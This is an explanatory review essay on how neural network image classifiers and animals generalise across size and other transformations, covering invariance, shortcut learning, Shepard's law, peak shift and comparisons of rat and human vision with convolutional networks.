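# Invariance and shortcut learning in neural networks: what generalisation across transformations shows

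## What it means for a response to generalise across a transformation

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture as input and outputs a label, such as "car" or "dog". It generalises across a transformation when its output stays correct for pictures that someone has altered in a controlled way, for instance by enlarging, shifting, rotating or blurring them. Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on photographs in which every car is about 100 pixels long, then tests it on cars 50 and 200 pixels long, and it still outputs "car". The network may have learned what a car looks like at any size, but quite different causes, some inside the network and some in the photographs, can produce the same result. Each cause would lead us to expect different outputs for new photographs.

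Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026) ran a version of this test in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*. They trained networks on photographs at a single size and tested them on copies of the test photographs rescaled by factors from 1/2 to 2. On STL-10, a dataset whose ten categories include cars, networks designed with a mechanism for handling size labelled between 88.2% and 89.5% of the photographs correctly at the training size. Most versions lost no accuracy at sizes up to twice that. Towards half size, accuracy fell by as much as 9 to 11.5 percentage points, probably because shrinking a picture removes detail. Related networks without the mechanism lost accuracy sharply once the size moved away from the trained one, and the loss grew with the distance. A network can therefore pass the engineer's test, or something close to it, but is not guaranteed to.

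### The basic terms

A transformation is a controlled change to the input, such as doubling the width and height of an image. Testing a network at many sizes gives a generalisation gradient, a curve that plots the network's response or accuracy against the distance of some property, here size, from its trained value. The term comes from research on animal learning. *Searching for nothing* describes a standard example, in which Jenkins and Harrison trained pigeons to respond to a 1,000 Hz tone for food. The birds later responded at a high rate to tones close to 1,000 Hz and less and less to tones further away. Animal studies have also tested generalisation across size. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats learned to approach a panel of one length, and the experimenters then measured how strongly they approached panels of other lengths.

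A gradient is flat when the response hardly changes over the tested range. The result holds only for that range, so a curve that is flat between half size and double size does not show what the response would be to objects eight times as large.

Robustness means that a model stays about as accurate when its inputs are transformed, whatever the reason. For example, a classifier that labels 90% of sharp photographs correctly and 89% of the same photographs after blurring is robust to that amount of blur.

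Invariance is a stricter notion. Write x for an image, g for a transformation, gx for the transformed image and f for the network. The network's output is invariant to g if

f(gx) = f(x).

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier, which should make the same prediction for a picture and its mirror image because mirroring does not turn a cat into a dog. The equation requires more than a correct answer. Suppose a classifier gives the label "car" a probability of 0.95 for a picture of a car at full size and 0.60 for the same picture at half size. Its chosen label is correct and invariant, but its probabilities are not invariant.

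One can also apply the equation to part of the network, such as the activity in an early layer, and the result may differ from the result for the final label. *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (Zaidi, Boix and colleagues, 2020) uses "invariance" only for this internal activity and "robustness" only for accuracy. *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* (Jansson and Lindeberg, 2021) points out that some computer-vision papers use the word "invariant" more loosely, calling a system scale-invariant merely because it can process objects of varying sizes.

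Equivariance describes a response that changes in a fixed, predictable way when the input changes:

f(gx) = g f(x).

An object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds, should be equivariant to rotation, meaning that if someone rotates the photograph, the positions of the boxes should rotate with it. The transformation of the output may take a different form from the transformation of the input. If an image's width and height double, a network that estimates an object's length in pixels is equivariant if its estimate also doubles, say from 50 to 100. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) uses separate symbols for the two transformations in its formal definition, and invariance is then the special case in which the transformation of the output changes nothing.

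Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard design for image recognition over much of the past decade, apply the same small filters at every position in the image. According to *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), this makes their convolutional layers equivariant to shifts, meaning that when an object moves, the pattern of activity moves with it, apart from sampling effects. It does not make them equivariant to changes of size.

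Neither equation depends on whether the answer is right. A network that outputs "car" for every picture satisfies f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation, but it is useless. Kvinge and colleagues found that untrained networks with random weights can score as more invariant than networks with learned or hard-coded invariance. A similar problem arises in psychology. In the model of fear learning in *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour*, the response to a new stimulus is the strength of what the person learned multiplied by the stimulus's similarity to the original. If the learned strength is zero, the gradient is flat however strongly that person tends to generalise. A flat gradient is therefore informative only when it lies well above the level of guessing.

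A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the property the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that label cows correctly on grassland but fail when the cow stands somewhere unusual, such as a beach. Most cows in the training photographs stood on grass, so grass was a good enough predictor of the label "cow".

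### Apparent size, real-world size and distance

The word "size" can refer to two things in a photograph. Apparent size is the size of the object in the image, in pixels or in degrees of visual angle. Real-world size is the physical size of the object, whatever its distance from the camera. A simple camera model connects them, which Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, use for an object that faces the camera squarely:

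r = fR/Z

Here r is the apparent size, R is the real-world size, Z is the distance and f is the camera's focal length in pixels, not the network f above.

If the focal length f is 1,000 pixels, a square photograph 1,000 pixels across has a field of view of about 53 degrees, within the 40 to 60 degrees that Touvron and colleagues give as usual for cameras. A car 4 m long, seen from the side 20 m away, is 1,000 × 4 / 20 = 200 pixels long in the image. At 40 m it is 100 pixels long, the same as a 2 m object at 20 m. The formula depends on object size R and distance Z only through their ratio R/Z, so doubling both does not change the image size.

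Apparent size alone therefore doesn't determine real-world size or distance, and a viewer needs to know one to work out the other. If she knows that the object is a 4 m car, she can rearrange the formula to calculate that a car 100 pixels long is 1,000 × 4 / 100 = 40 m away. Without that knowledge, the same 100 pixels could equally come from a small object nearby or a large one far away.

Software can also change apparent size. Enlarging a photograph by a factor s turns r into sr, so doubling its width and height has the same effect on an object's length in pixels as halving the camera's distance from the object. But a camera that moves closer also records finer detail, while software can only stretch the existing pixels. Tests that rescale images therefore only approximate tests that move the camera.

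Standard image preparation also rescales objects unintentionally. For training, engineers usually cut a random region out of each photograph and resize it, while for testing they take one large region from the centre. Touvron and colleagues calculated that, with standard settings, an object appears at test time at about 0.80 of its training size on average, and sometimes at only a third. Researchers who want to plot a gradient over apparent size therefore have to measure the object's size in the image that reaches the network, after all such steps.

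### Two roles for apparent size

Whether a flat gradient over apparent size is desirable depends on the task. If the task is to decide whether a picture contains a car, apparent size is a nuisance property, one that varies but should not affect the response. The same car should get the label "car" at 20 m and at 40 m, so the ideal gradient is flat.

If the question is "How much of the picture does this object take up?", apparent size becomes the target property, which the response should track. The response should rise as the object grows in the image, so a flat gradient over size would be a failure. The gradients over shape, position and colour should be flat, so that a red car on the left and a blue boat on the right, both 100 pixels long, get the same answer.

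Many systems need both kinds of response at once. When someone enlarges a photograph, an object detector should give the object the same label but draw a larger box around it. Perzanowski and Lindeberg built networks that also combine the two, processing each image at several scales in parallel. As the test images grew, the scale that contributed most to the classification grew in proportion, while accuracy stayed nearly flat over much of the range. A network can therefore have a flat gradient at its output and still carry precise information about size at earlier stages.

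### Four mechanisms behind a flat gradient

Several things could explain why the engineer's classifier labels cars correctly at 50, 100 and 200 pixels. One is resemblance between images. The enlarged car may still be more like the training cars than like anything else in the training set, so the network gives the same response. Another is built-in invariance, where the designers arranged the network's computation so that a change of size does not change the output. The invariance could also be learned, if training on some objects at many sizes led the network to represent an object in the same way at each size. Or the network may rely on a shortcut, such as the road under the car, which still predicts the label after the car has changed size.

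Accuracy alone does not distinguish between these. Jansson and Lindeberg provide a clear numerical example in their experiments with handwritten digits. They compared a network with built-in size invariance, trained on digits of a single size, with a standard CNN trained on digits of many sizes.

| Network | Sizes in training | Mean accuracy, test sizes 1 to 4 | Mean accuracy, test sizes 4 to 8 |
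|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in size invariance | 2 only | 99.36% | 96.55% |
| Standard CNN | 1 to 4 | 99.09% | 73.98% |
| Standard CNN | 2 only | 79.88% | 26.08% |

A researcher who tested only sizes 1 to 4 would see accuracies of 99.36% and 99.09% and have no reason to suspect that the two networks work differently. Beyond size 4, their accuracies differ by more than 22 percentage points. Accuracy revealed the difference only after the test went beyond the sizes on which the CNN had trained, and tests that stay within the training range are much more common.

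Shortcuts are a harder problem because a wider range of sizes may not expose them. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger. The network could therefore classify the images correctly by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels, or location. All three rules score equally well on new images that follow the same pattern.

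The pixel-counting rule fails when the drawings are enlarged, because a large moon has as many white pixels as a star. The shape rule and the location rule both work at every size, as long as each drawing stays in its usual place, so both produce a flat gradient. Only a test that moves the drawings can distinguish them. When Geirhos and colleagues ran such a test, their network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been using location. A flat gradient over size can therefore rule out only cues that change with size.

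Even when a network's output is truly invariant, its internal representations may not be. Kvinge and colleagues prove that a network can be invariant as a whole when neither its feature extractor nor its classifier is invariant by itself. For example, one group of units might respond only to small cars and another only to large cars, with a final step that outputs "car" if either group is active. The label would not change with size, but no part of the network before that step would represent cars regardless of size. Zaidi and colleagues raise this possibility for networks trained on both normal and transformed images, where some parts of the network may specialise in one kind of image or the other.

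*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks in an extreme case. Each draws a single picture, a skull, by computing the colour of every point from its coordinates. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from ordinary training. Each picture shows its network's output for every point it can receive, and the two pictures match, but the networks' internal activity differs radically. This establishes that identical behaviour, even over all inputs, can come from very different internals. Because these are toy networks and not classifiers, the result isn't evidence about how often this happens in practice.

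Psychologists have met the same difficulty with people and animals. In *How do we generalize?*, Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021) warn against equating a successful generalisation judgement with any one mechanism, because a learner could reach it through a general summary of past experience or by recalling a few separate memories at the moment of the test. They also doubt that these mechanisms are mutually exclusive. The same applies to networks. Perzanowski and Lindeberg mapped which regions of a correctly labelled bird photograph drove the response of a network with built-in size invariance. The part of the network that handles medium scales focused on the bird's head, while the part that handles fine scales focused on the background, which they suggest may help the classification. The network may therefore rely on the background as well as on its size invariance.

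## How to read the shape of a generalisation gradient

The term "generalisation gradient" and the method for measuring one come from research on animal learning. In 1956 Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish used food rewards to train pigeons to peck at a key lit at 580 nanometres, which looks yellow to people. They then stopped the rewards and lit the key at other wavelengths. The pigeons kept pecking, but less often the more the wavelength differed from 580. Withholding food matters because rewarding pecks at a new colour would train the birds on that colour too.

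Later researchers ran the same kind of test with image size. Kirkpatrick, in *Invariance*, describes pigeons that learned to peck one of four keys depending on whether a screen showed a line drawing of a watering can, an iron, a desk lamp or a sailboat. During training every drawing had the same size. The test used seven sizes, from 25% to 250% of the original, and guessing would give 25% accuracy. The birds could recognise resized drawings, with accuracy above chance at every size but the smallest, but they were most accurate at the trained size and became less accurate as the change grew. Other pigeon experiments found an effect at much smaller changes. Lazareva and Share (2017) cite one from 1958 in which making a stimulus 22% larger or smaller noticeably reduced responding.

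Kirkpatrick's gradient was asymmetric, since enlarging a drawing reduced accuracy less than shrinking it did. The choice of test sizes may be part of the reason. The screen limited how large a drawing could be, so the largest was only about 1.3 doublings from the trained size, while the smallest was two halvings away. But unequal ranges cannot explain the result in *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, where rats approached a panel of twice the trained length more strongly than the trained panel itself.

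### Shepard's law

Curves like these are hard to compare because their shape depends on the units. Ten nanometres can be an obvious change of colour in one part of the spectrum and a barely visible one in another. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, therefore measured distance in a "psychological space". A procedure called multidimensional scaling builds this space from behaviour. It starts from how similar people or animals find each pair of stimuli, judged for example by how often they confuse them, and places the stimuli as points so that similar pairs lie close together. Shepard found that the strength of generalisation, g, falls roughly exponentially with the distance d in this space:

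g(d) = exp(−kd)

The constant k sets how quickly the response falls. If k is 1, the response is 37% of its full strength at distance 1, 14% at distance 2 and 5% at distance 3.

Shepard's explanation starts from a problem that any learner faces. A bird that has eaten one tasty berry can infer that some region of its psychological space, which Shepard called a consequential region, contains tasty things. But it does not know how large the region is or where it ends. A second berry is likely to be tasty if it probably lies in the same region as the first.

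In one dimension, suppose the region is an interval of length s that contains the first berry, and that every such position is equally likely. The chance that it also contains a berry at distance d falls in a straight line, as 1 − d/s, until d reaches s, and is zero beyond that. But the bird doesn't know s, so it has to average over the possible lengths. If lengths of 2 and 6 are equally likely, the average falls from 1 to 1/3 over the first 2 units of distance, then takes another 4 units to reach zero. The average is exactly exp(−kd) if the probability density of s is k²s exp(−ks), and Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, note that various other assumptions also give roughly exponential curves.

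Papers on Shepard's law call this shape "concave" or "concave upward", meaning that the curve drops steeply and then levels off. Most mathematics textbooks call the same curve convex. A reader could easily take "concave gradient" to mean the opposite, a curve with a flat top and steep sides.

The law may be circular, because the distances come from the same similarity judgements that the curve then describes. Marjieh and colleagues point out that the standard version of the scaling procedure assumes only that similarity falls with distance, and leaves the form of the curve open. They also tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, using 214,200 existing similarity ratings and 390,819 new generalisation judgements. For the new judgements, they told people that the animal in one picture had a certain enzyme and asked how likely the animal in another picture was to have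 it too. An exponential curve fitted the similarity ratings better than a straight line in all three categories.

### Bell curves and curves that keep rising

In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans and distinguished two kinds of stimulus dimension. On a rearrangement dimension, such as the colour of a light, the total amount of stimulation stays the same but its pattern across the sense organ changes. Gradients on these dimensions peak close to the familiar stimulus, and a Gaussian (bell curve) describes them better than an exponential. On an intensity dimension, such as loudness, the total amount of stimulation changes. Gradients on these dimensions are often monotonic (they keep rising in one direction), and some new stimuli produce considerably stronger responses than the familiar one.

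A Gaussian and an exponential differ most visibly near the trained value, where the Gaussian is rounded and the exponential comes to a sharp point. At a distance of 0.25, a Gaussian of width 1 is still at 97% of its peak, while exp(−d) has dropped to 78%. Someone who tested only small changes in size could therefore mistake a Gaussian for a flat gradient. According to *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022), Shepard expected an exponential after a single training trial and an immediate test, but he expected internal noise to turn it into a Gaussian when there were several similar training stimuli and a delay before the test.

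Intensity is a more serious difficulty for Shepard. If the response falls with distance, no stimulus can produce a stronger response than the trained one, because nothing is closer to a stimulus than itself. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* (1999), proposed replacing distance with the overlap between the patterns of activity that two stimuli cause in the sense organ:

a·b = Σ aᵢbᵢ

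Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activities of receptor i for stimuli a and b. A louder version of a sound activates the same receptors more strongly, so the original sound can overlap more with the louder version than with itself.

Apparent size may be either kind of dimension, depending on whether the figure is solid or an outline. In a simple model, each receptor in a row is fully active if a solid bar covers it and silent otherwise. If the trained bar covers four receptors, a bar covering only the middle two has an overlap of 2 with it. A bar covering eight, including the original four, has an overlap of 4, the same as the trained bar has with itself. Shrinking the bar should therefore weaken the response, but enlarging it should not. Resizing an outline drawing in either direction reduces the overlap, because its lines move onto different receptors.

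This may partly explain why pigeons that saw line drawings did best at the trained size while rats preferred a longer panel. It can't be the full explanation, because the calculation predicts an equal response to the longer panel and the rats responded more strongly to it. The species and tasks also differed. Still, the example shows that a response can persist when an object is enlarged simply because the larger object provides more stimulation, without any mechanism that corrects for size.

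### Peak shift

If an experimenter rewards an animal for responding to one stimulus but not to a similar one, the animal often responds most strongly to a stimulus beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. Livesey and McLaren (2009) describe Kenneth Spence's 1937 explanation as overlapping gradients of excitation and inhibition. In this account, rewarded training raises the tendency to respond around one value, unrewarded training lowers it around the other, and the strength of the response is the excitation minus the inhibition.

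Suppose the rewarded size is 4 and the unrewarded size is 3, in arbitrary units. Let the excitation be a Gaussian of width 1 centred on 4, and the inhibition a Gaussian of the same width and half the height centred on 3. The response to a size x is then

r(x) = exp(−(x − 4)²/2) − ½ exp(−(x − 3)²/2)

| Size x | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response r(x) | −0.17 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.13 |

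A negative value means that the animal does not respond. The peak is near 4.3 because the excitation curve is level at size 4 while the inhibition is still weakening, so their difference is still rising. If the unrewarded size is 2 instead of 3, the peak moves back to about 4.1. Pigeons showed the same pattern with coloured light in a 1959 experiment by Hanson, which Ghirlanda and Enquist use to test their overlap model. The closer the unrewarded wavelength was to the rewarded 550 nanometres, the further the peak moved from 550.

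A strong response to a new size is therefore weak evidence that the response does not depend on size. In this example the response depends only on size, yet it is strongest for a size absent from training. An experimenter who tested only sizes 4, 4.3 and 4.6 would measure 0.70, 0.74 and 0.70, and might well report a flat gradient.

The same could happen in an image classifier, since it is trained to distinguish categories and the objects in one category may usually look larger than those in another. Ghirlanda and Enquist showed in *How training and testing histories affect generalization* that a simple network model exhibits peak shift, and that certain training and testing procedures alter it as they do in animals.

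Ghirlanda and Enquist argue in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that Spence's subtraction cannot explain the ever-rising gradients found with intensity, because combining bell curves cannot produce them. In one of the experiments they discuss, rats learned to respond to noise at 78 decibels and not at 87, or the reverse. In both groups, the response grew from the unrewarded level towards the rewarded one. Livesey and McLaren write that most experiments in which people sort stimuli on a simple dimension have produced monotonic gradients, which rise or fall without a peak. A person who adopted a rule such as "the big ones belong in group A" would produce that result.

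Training on several rewarded values tends to widen the gradient. Kirkpatrick reports that pigeons trained on a single view of a chair, an aeroplane, a lamp and a flashlight did worse as the objects turned away from that view. Birds trained on three views had flatter gradients, and the flattest came from the most widely spaced views. The birds might have learned the parts of each object, but Kirkpatrick notes that a memory of several separate views would also account for the result. Gradients around separate memories can add up to a nearly flat one. For example, three Gaussians of width 1, centred on sizes 2, 4 and 6, add up to between 1.14 and 1.27 everywhere from size 2 to size 6. Kalish and Guttman trained pigeons on two or three colours and found that the birds did not follow this addition exactly.

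### Gradients measured in network feature spaces

Researchers have to infer an animal's psychological space from its behaviour, but they can read a network's internal activity directly. For each image, the activities of a layer's units form a list of numbers, often called an embedding. The distance between two embeddings measures how differently the layer represents the two images.

In *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models*, Carstensen, Frankland and Favila (2025) used such distances to test Shepard's law with 26 trained vision models. They took six sets of 120 photographs for which people had already rated the similarity of every pair. For each pair, they calculated the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two photographs' embeddings in the model's last hidden layer. They then sorted the pairs into 100 bins by distance and plotted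 the average human similarity rating against the average distance for each bin.

The curves dropped steeply and then levelled off. A Gaussian fitted best overall, accounting for about 86% of the variation in the averages. *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization* (Carstensen, Favila and Frankland, 2025), a longer paper on 24 models, gives 85% for a Gaussian, 82% for an exponential and 68% for a straight line. With distance measured by comparing raw pixels, no curve reliably beat a straight line across all six sets. In VGG11, an older convolutional network, curves had a clear advantage only in the last four hidden layers.

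The vertical axis in these results shows human ratings, not the output of any network. The results are therefore good evidence that distances inside the networks resemble distances in human psychological space, but not evidence that a network trained on one stimulus would respond to others according to Shepard's law. Even for people, a similarity rating is an imperfect measure of generalisation. Marjieh and colleagues found that similarity and generalisation judgements correlated at 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables.

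The fit was also worst for pairs that people found very similar. For example, two pictures of giraffes could be further apart in the network than the human ratings would suggest. This matters for invariance because two pictures of the same object at different sizes should be among the most similar pairs.

An earlier study by Rustom and colleagues did plot a network's own response. They trained AlexNet, another convolutional network, to sort photographs of clearly visible and camouflaged animals into 15 kinds, each with its own output unit. They compressed the activities of the 15 units into three dimensions, so that each photograph became a point, and plotted the activity of the correct unit against the photograph's distance from the centre of its group. The activity fell with distance in a nearly straight line, without the steep drop and long tail of Shepard's curve.

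But the researchers got this line only after moving the centre. When they measured from the average position of each group, the data split into two branches, one rising with distance and one falling. They then searched a grid of points for a "true center" from which activity fell steadily, so the steady fall is partly a result of the search.

The straightness probably has a simple geometric cause. The activity on the vertical axis is one of the 15 numbers the researchers used to build the space, so it should change roughly in proportion to position in that space. Imagine five photographs at positions 1 to 5 on a line, with activities that also run from 1 to 5. If distance is measured from the average position, 3, the photographs at 1 and 5 are equally far away but have very different activities, so the plot has two branches. If distance is measured from position 5, activity decreases in a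 straight line as distance grows. Camouflaged photographs fell on the same line as clear ones even when only clear ones had been used to train the network and set the centre, so the pattern is more than an accident of the search, but the same geometry could produce it.

The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things, so there's no reason to expect the same curve from both. Carstensen and colleagues compared pairs of images across a whole hidden layer and asked how similar people found them. Rustom and colleagues measured how far an image lay from a chosen point in a compressed version of the network's output, and how active one part of that output was.

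### The choice of axis

The same issue arises with apparent size. Suppose a network trained on cars 100 pixels long gives the label "car" a probability of 0.90 at that length, 0.80 at 50 and 200 pixels, and 0.70 at 25 and 400 pixels. If the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of size, the gradient is symmetric and falls by 0.10 with every doubling or halving. If the axis shows pixels, the probability falls to 0.70 over 75 pixels on the left and 300 on the right, so the network looks four times as sensitive to shrinking as to enlarging.

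For pigeons, a logarithmic size axis seems better than a linear one. Peissig, Kirkpatrick, Young and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of varying stimulus size on object recognition in pigeons*, changed the sizes of shapes both in equal steps and in equal ratios to see which would make increases and decreases equally hard. The birds' performance fitted the logarithmic scale better. A logarithmic axis also suits photographs, because halving the distance between camera and object doubles the object's apparent size.

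Using distance in the network's own features as the horizontal axis can change the gradient's shape much more. If enlarging the same car from 100 to 400 pixels moves its embedding by only 0.04, on a scale where the two most different test images are 1 apart, the probability falls by 0.20 within the first 4% of the axis and the curve looks steep. In another network with the same probabilities, the enlargement might move the embedding by 0.8, and the curve would look gentle. If a network's features did not change with size, every size would be at distance zero and there would be no curve. Feature distance is therefore the wrong horizontal axis for testing whether a response generalises across size. It is more useful on the vertical axis, plotted against the logarithm of size, where it shows how much the features change.

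The choice of which response to measure can also flatten a curve. Consider a classifier with two categories, in which the activity of the "car" unit is 4 − 2d at distance d from the trained image and the activity of the other unit stays at 0. Classifiers usually convert activities into probabilities with a function called softmax, which here gives "car" a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−(4 − 2d))). Between distances 0 and 1, the activity halves from 4 to 2, but the probability falls only from 0.98 to 0.88. At large distances the probability shrinks almost exponentially, as in Shepard's law, although the activity falls linearly. Accuracy depends only on which label has the higher probability, so it would stay at 100% up to distance 2 and then drop to zero.

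## When transformed images resemble the training images

Overlap can sustain the response to an enlarged bar, and it can do the same in a classifier that chooses between two objects. The simplest such classifier is a linear readout, which multiplies the brightness xᵢ of each pixel by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

s = Σ wᵢxᵢ

It outputs one label if s is positive and the other if s is negative.

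Suppose the task is to tell a white T from an upside-down T on a black screen. The T's crossbar is 6 pixels wide and lies just above the middle of the screen. Its stem is 2 pixels wide and lies just below the middle. Both parts are 1 pixel high. Let white pixels count as 1 and black pixels as 0, with weights of +1 above the middle and −1 below it. The T then scores 6 − 2 = 4, and the upside-down T scores −4. If both letters double in width and height, growing outwards from the middle, the scores become 24 − 8 = 16 and −16.

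The readout labels both letters correctly at both sizes, but it only compares the brightness of the top and bottom halves of the screen. Its score isn't invariant, since it quadruples when the letter doubles in size.

### Rats and two rendered objects

Rats can solve visual tasks with rules about as simple as this. *A rodent model for the study of invariant visual object recognition* (Zoccolan, Oertelt and colleagues, 2009) cites an earlier experiment from which researchers concluded that rats trained to tell shapes apart relied on cues such as the brightness of the lower half of the display. Zoccolan and colleagues designed their own task to disrupt such cues.

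Six rats learned to lick a tube on the left when they saw one computer-drawn object and a tube on the right when they saw another. Each object had three lobes. At first the objects always faced forward and spanned 40 degrees of visual angle. The researchers then gradually shrank them to as little as 15 degrees and, in separate sessions, turned them by up to 60 degrees to either side. Because only one property varied at a time, the rats trained on 14 of the 54 possible combinations of six sizes and nine angles.

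The test added the other 40 combinations. The rats scored well above chance (50%) on nearly all of them, and their accuracy was already high the first time they saw each one. They did about as well on combinations that never earned a reward as on rewarded ones of similar size. Zoccolan and colleagues concluded that rats are capable of invariant object recognition.

They also argued against a low-level explanation. On average, two pictures of the same object differed almost twice as much in their pixels as pictures of the two different objects at matching size and angle. But this comparison weights every pixel equally, and a linear readout does not. In the example above, the small T differs from the large T in 24 pixels and from the small upside-down T in only 8, yet the readout always separates the two letters.

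Vinken and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats*, tested the low-level explanation directly. They fed the pictures from the rat study to AlexNet and to VGG16, a deeper convolutional network, both already trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. For each layer, they trained a linear readout on the layer's activity for the 14 combinations that the rats had trained on, then tested it on the other 40. A linear readout adds no complex processing of its own, so if it succeeds, the layer's activity must already separate the two objects in a way that carries over to new sizes and angles.

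Readouts from every layer of the network passed the test, and the one from the first convolutional layer was almost perfect on the new combinations. A readout from raw pixels alone correctly labelled 93% of the training pictures and 89% of the new ones. The rats' success on new combinations is therefore not evidence that they recognised the objects in an invariant way, because an animal that weighted patches of light and dark could have done the same.

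The rats' errors give some reason to doubt that they used such a rule. The rats were most accurate at the size and angle most common in training and less accurate further away. Vinken and Op de Beeck fitted a regression that predicted the rats' accuracy on the training combinations from a layer's activity, then used it to predict their accuracy on the new ones. The first convolutional layer accounted for about 35 to 50% of the variation in accuracy between the new combinations. Higher convolutional layers accounted for more than 80%, and the final, fully connected layers did no better.

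The first layer is enough to match the rats' overall success, but later layers better predict which pictures the rats found difficult. This suggests that rats do more than compare pixels. It is weaker evidence that they use features learned for recognising objects, since networks with random weights reproduced the main results.

The reanalysis also left out part of the original experiment, in which the rats saw the objects lit from new directions. The new lighting often swapped the bright and dark parts of an object. The rats still chose correctly about 75% of the time, and were above chance in 14 of 15 lighting conditions. A pixel readout might do worse on these pictures, but the objects' outlines stayed the same, so a rule based on outline could still have worked.

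In another experiment that Vinken and Op de Beeck reanalysed, rats had to tell one object from 11 others at several sizes. Some rats did much better than the rest, and the original researchers inferred that these rats used a more complex strategy. But the first convolutional layer accounted for about 85% of the variation in accuracy between pictures in both good and poor performers. The two groups may just have weighted the same simple features differently.

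Low-level resemblance could explain all but one of the three experiments. In the exception, rats learned to pick out videos that showed a rat, then did the same with 40 new videos. When the alternative was a scrambled version of the video, readouts from the first network layers did almost as well as the rats. When it was a natural video of some other moving object, the first layers performed at chance, and AlexNet matched the rats only from its fourth convolutional layer onwards. Untrained networks did worse than the rats at every layer, so the learned features made a difference in this case.

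Rats may well use more than resemblance. According to *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition*, they recognise a new view partly because it looks similar to views they know, and partly because they gradually learn each new view. There is also evidence from the brain. In *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*, Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues (2017) recorded from a series of visual areas in rats and found that neurons in the later areas carried much less low-level information about the image.

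### Image pairs chosen by a network

Vinken and Op de Beeck recommended that researchers run a network on their pictures before an experiment instead of years afterwards. Schnell, Leemans and colleagues did this before testing 11 rats and 45 people in *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans* (2023). The rats and people had to choose between a target, which had a concave body and three spheres in a horizontal row, and a distractor, which had a convex body and three spheres on a diagonal.

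The researchers trained a linear readout on each layer of AlexNet with the same pictures the rats had trained on. They then drew 10,000 random pairs of a target and a distractor, rotated and lit in various ways, and calculated how well the early and late layers separated each pair. From these pairs they built two tests, which I will call the late-layer test and the early-layer test. In the late-layer test, the late layers separated the objects well and the early layers were close to chance. In the early-layer test, the reverse was true.

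The rats chose correctly in 64.8% of trials on the early-layer test and 56.5% on the late-layer test, which was slightly but reliably above chance. People did better on the late-layer test than on the early-layer one. Across all nine tests of new pictures, people averaged 94% and the rats 62%.

Simple image properties gave a similar result. Across the 287 test pairs, the rats' accuracy correlated at 0.39 with a measure of brightness and at 0.34 with a measure of how closely the pixels matched the original training pair. These correlations are fairly substantial, because the rats' accuracy on each pair was a noisy measurement, with a reliability of 0.58. The corresponding correlations for people were −0.12 and 0.12.

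Poor eyesight could explain part of the difference between the species. To reduce this problem, Schnell and colleagues showed people each pair briefly, to the sides of where they were looking, and followed it with a noise pattern. According to the journal's assessment, it was still unclear how much of the difference came from the rats' lower acuity. Eyesight and strategy are hard to separate because an animal that sees only coarse patches of light can base its strategy on little else. Small brains are probably not the whole explanation, because *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* reports that marmosets, which are small monkeys, were far better than rats at recognising objects.

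### Making transformations comparable

Resemblance also makes transformations harder to compare. If a network tolerates a 20% change in size better than a 60-degree rotation, that may be because the rotation changed the picture more.

An early comparison of people and networks had this limitation. In *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016) ran 10 experiments in which 89 people saw cars, ships, motorcycles and animals for 25 milliseconds or less and had to name the category. The objects varied in size and position by up to 60%, and were rotated by up to 90 degrees either in the plane of the picture or in depth, which brings a different side of the object into view. Rotation in depth was by far the hardest for people, followed by size, rotation in the plane and position. Broadly the same variations were difficult for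 AlexNet and a 19-layer network.

This ranking depends on the range of each transformation. If size had varied by up to 20% instead of 60%, it might well have come last. The researchers also trained the readouts on pictures with the same variation as the test pictures, so the network results don't measure generalisation from a single size or view.

Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, made the changes comparable by equating their effect on the pixels. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the brightness of pixel i before and after a transformation, the net pixel change is

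D = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

They turned each of ten objects in depth by 30 and by 75 degrees and calculated D for both turns. Then they shrank, moved or rotated the original picture until D was the same. On average, a 75-degree turn in depth changed the pixels as much as shrinking the object to 0.71 of its size, moving it by 2.7 degrees of visual angle, or rotating it in the plane by about 40 degrees.

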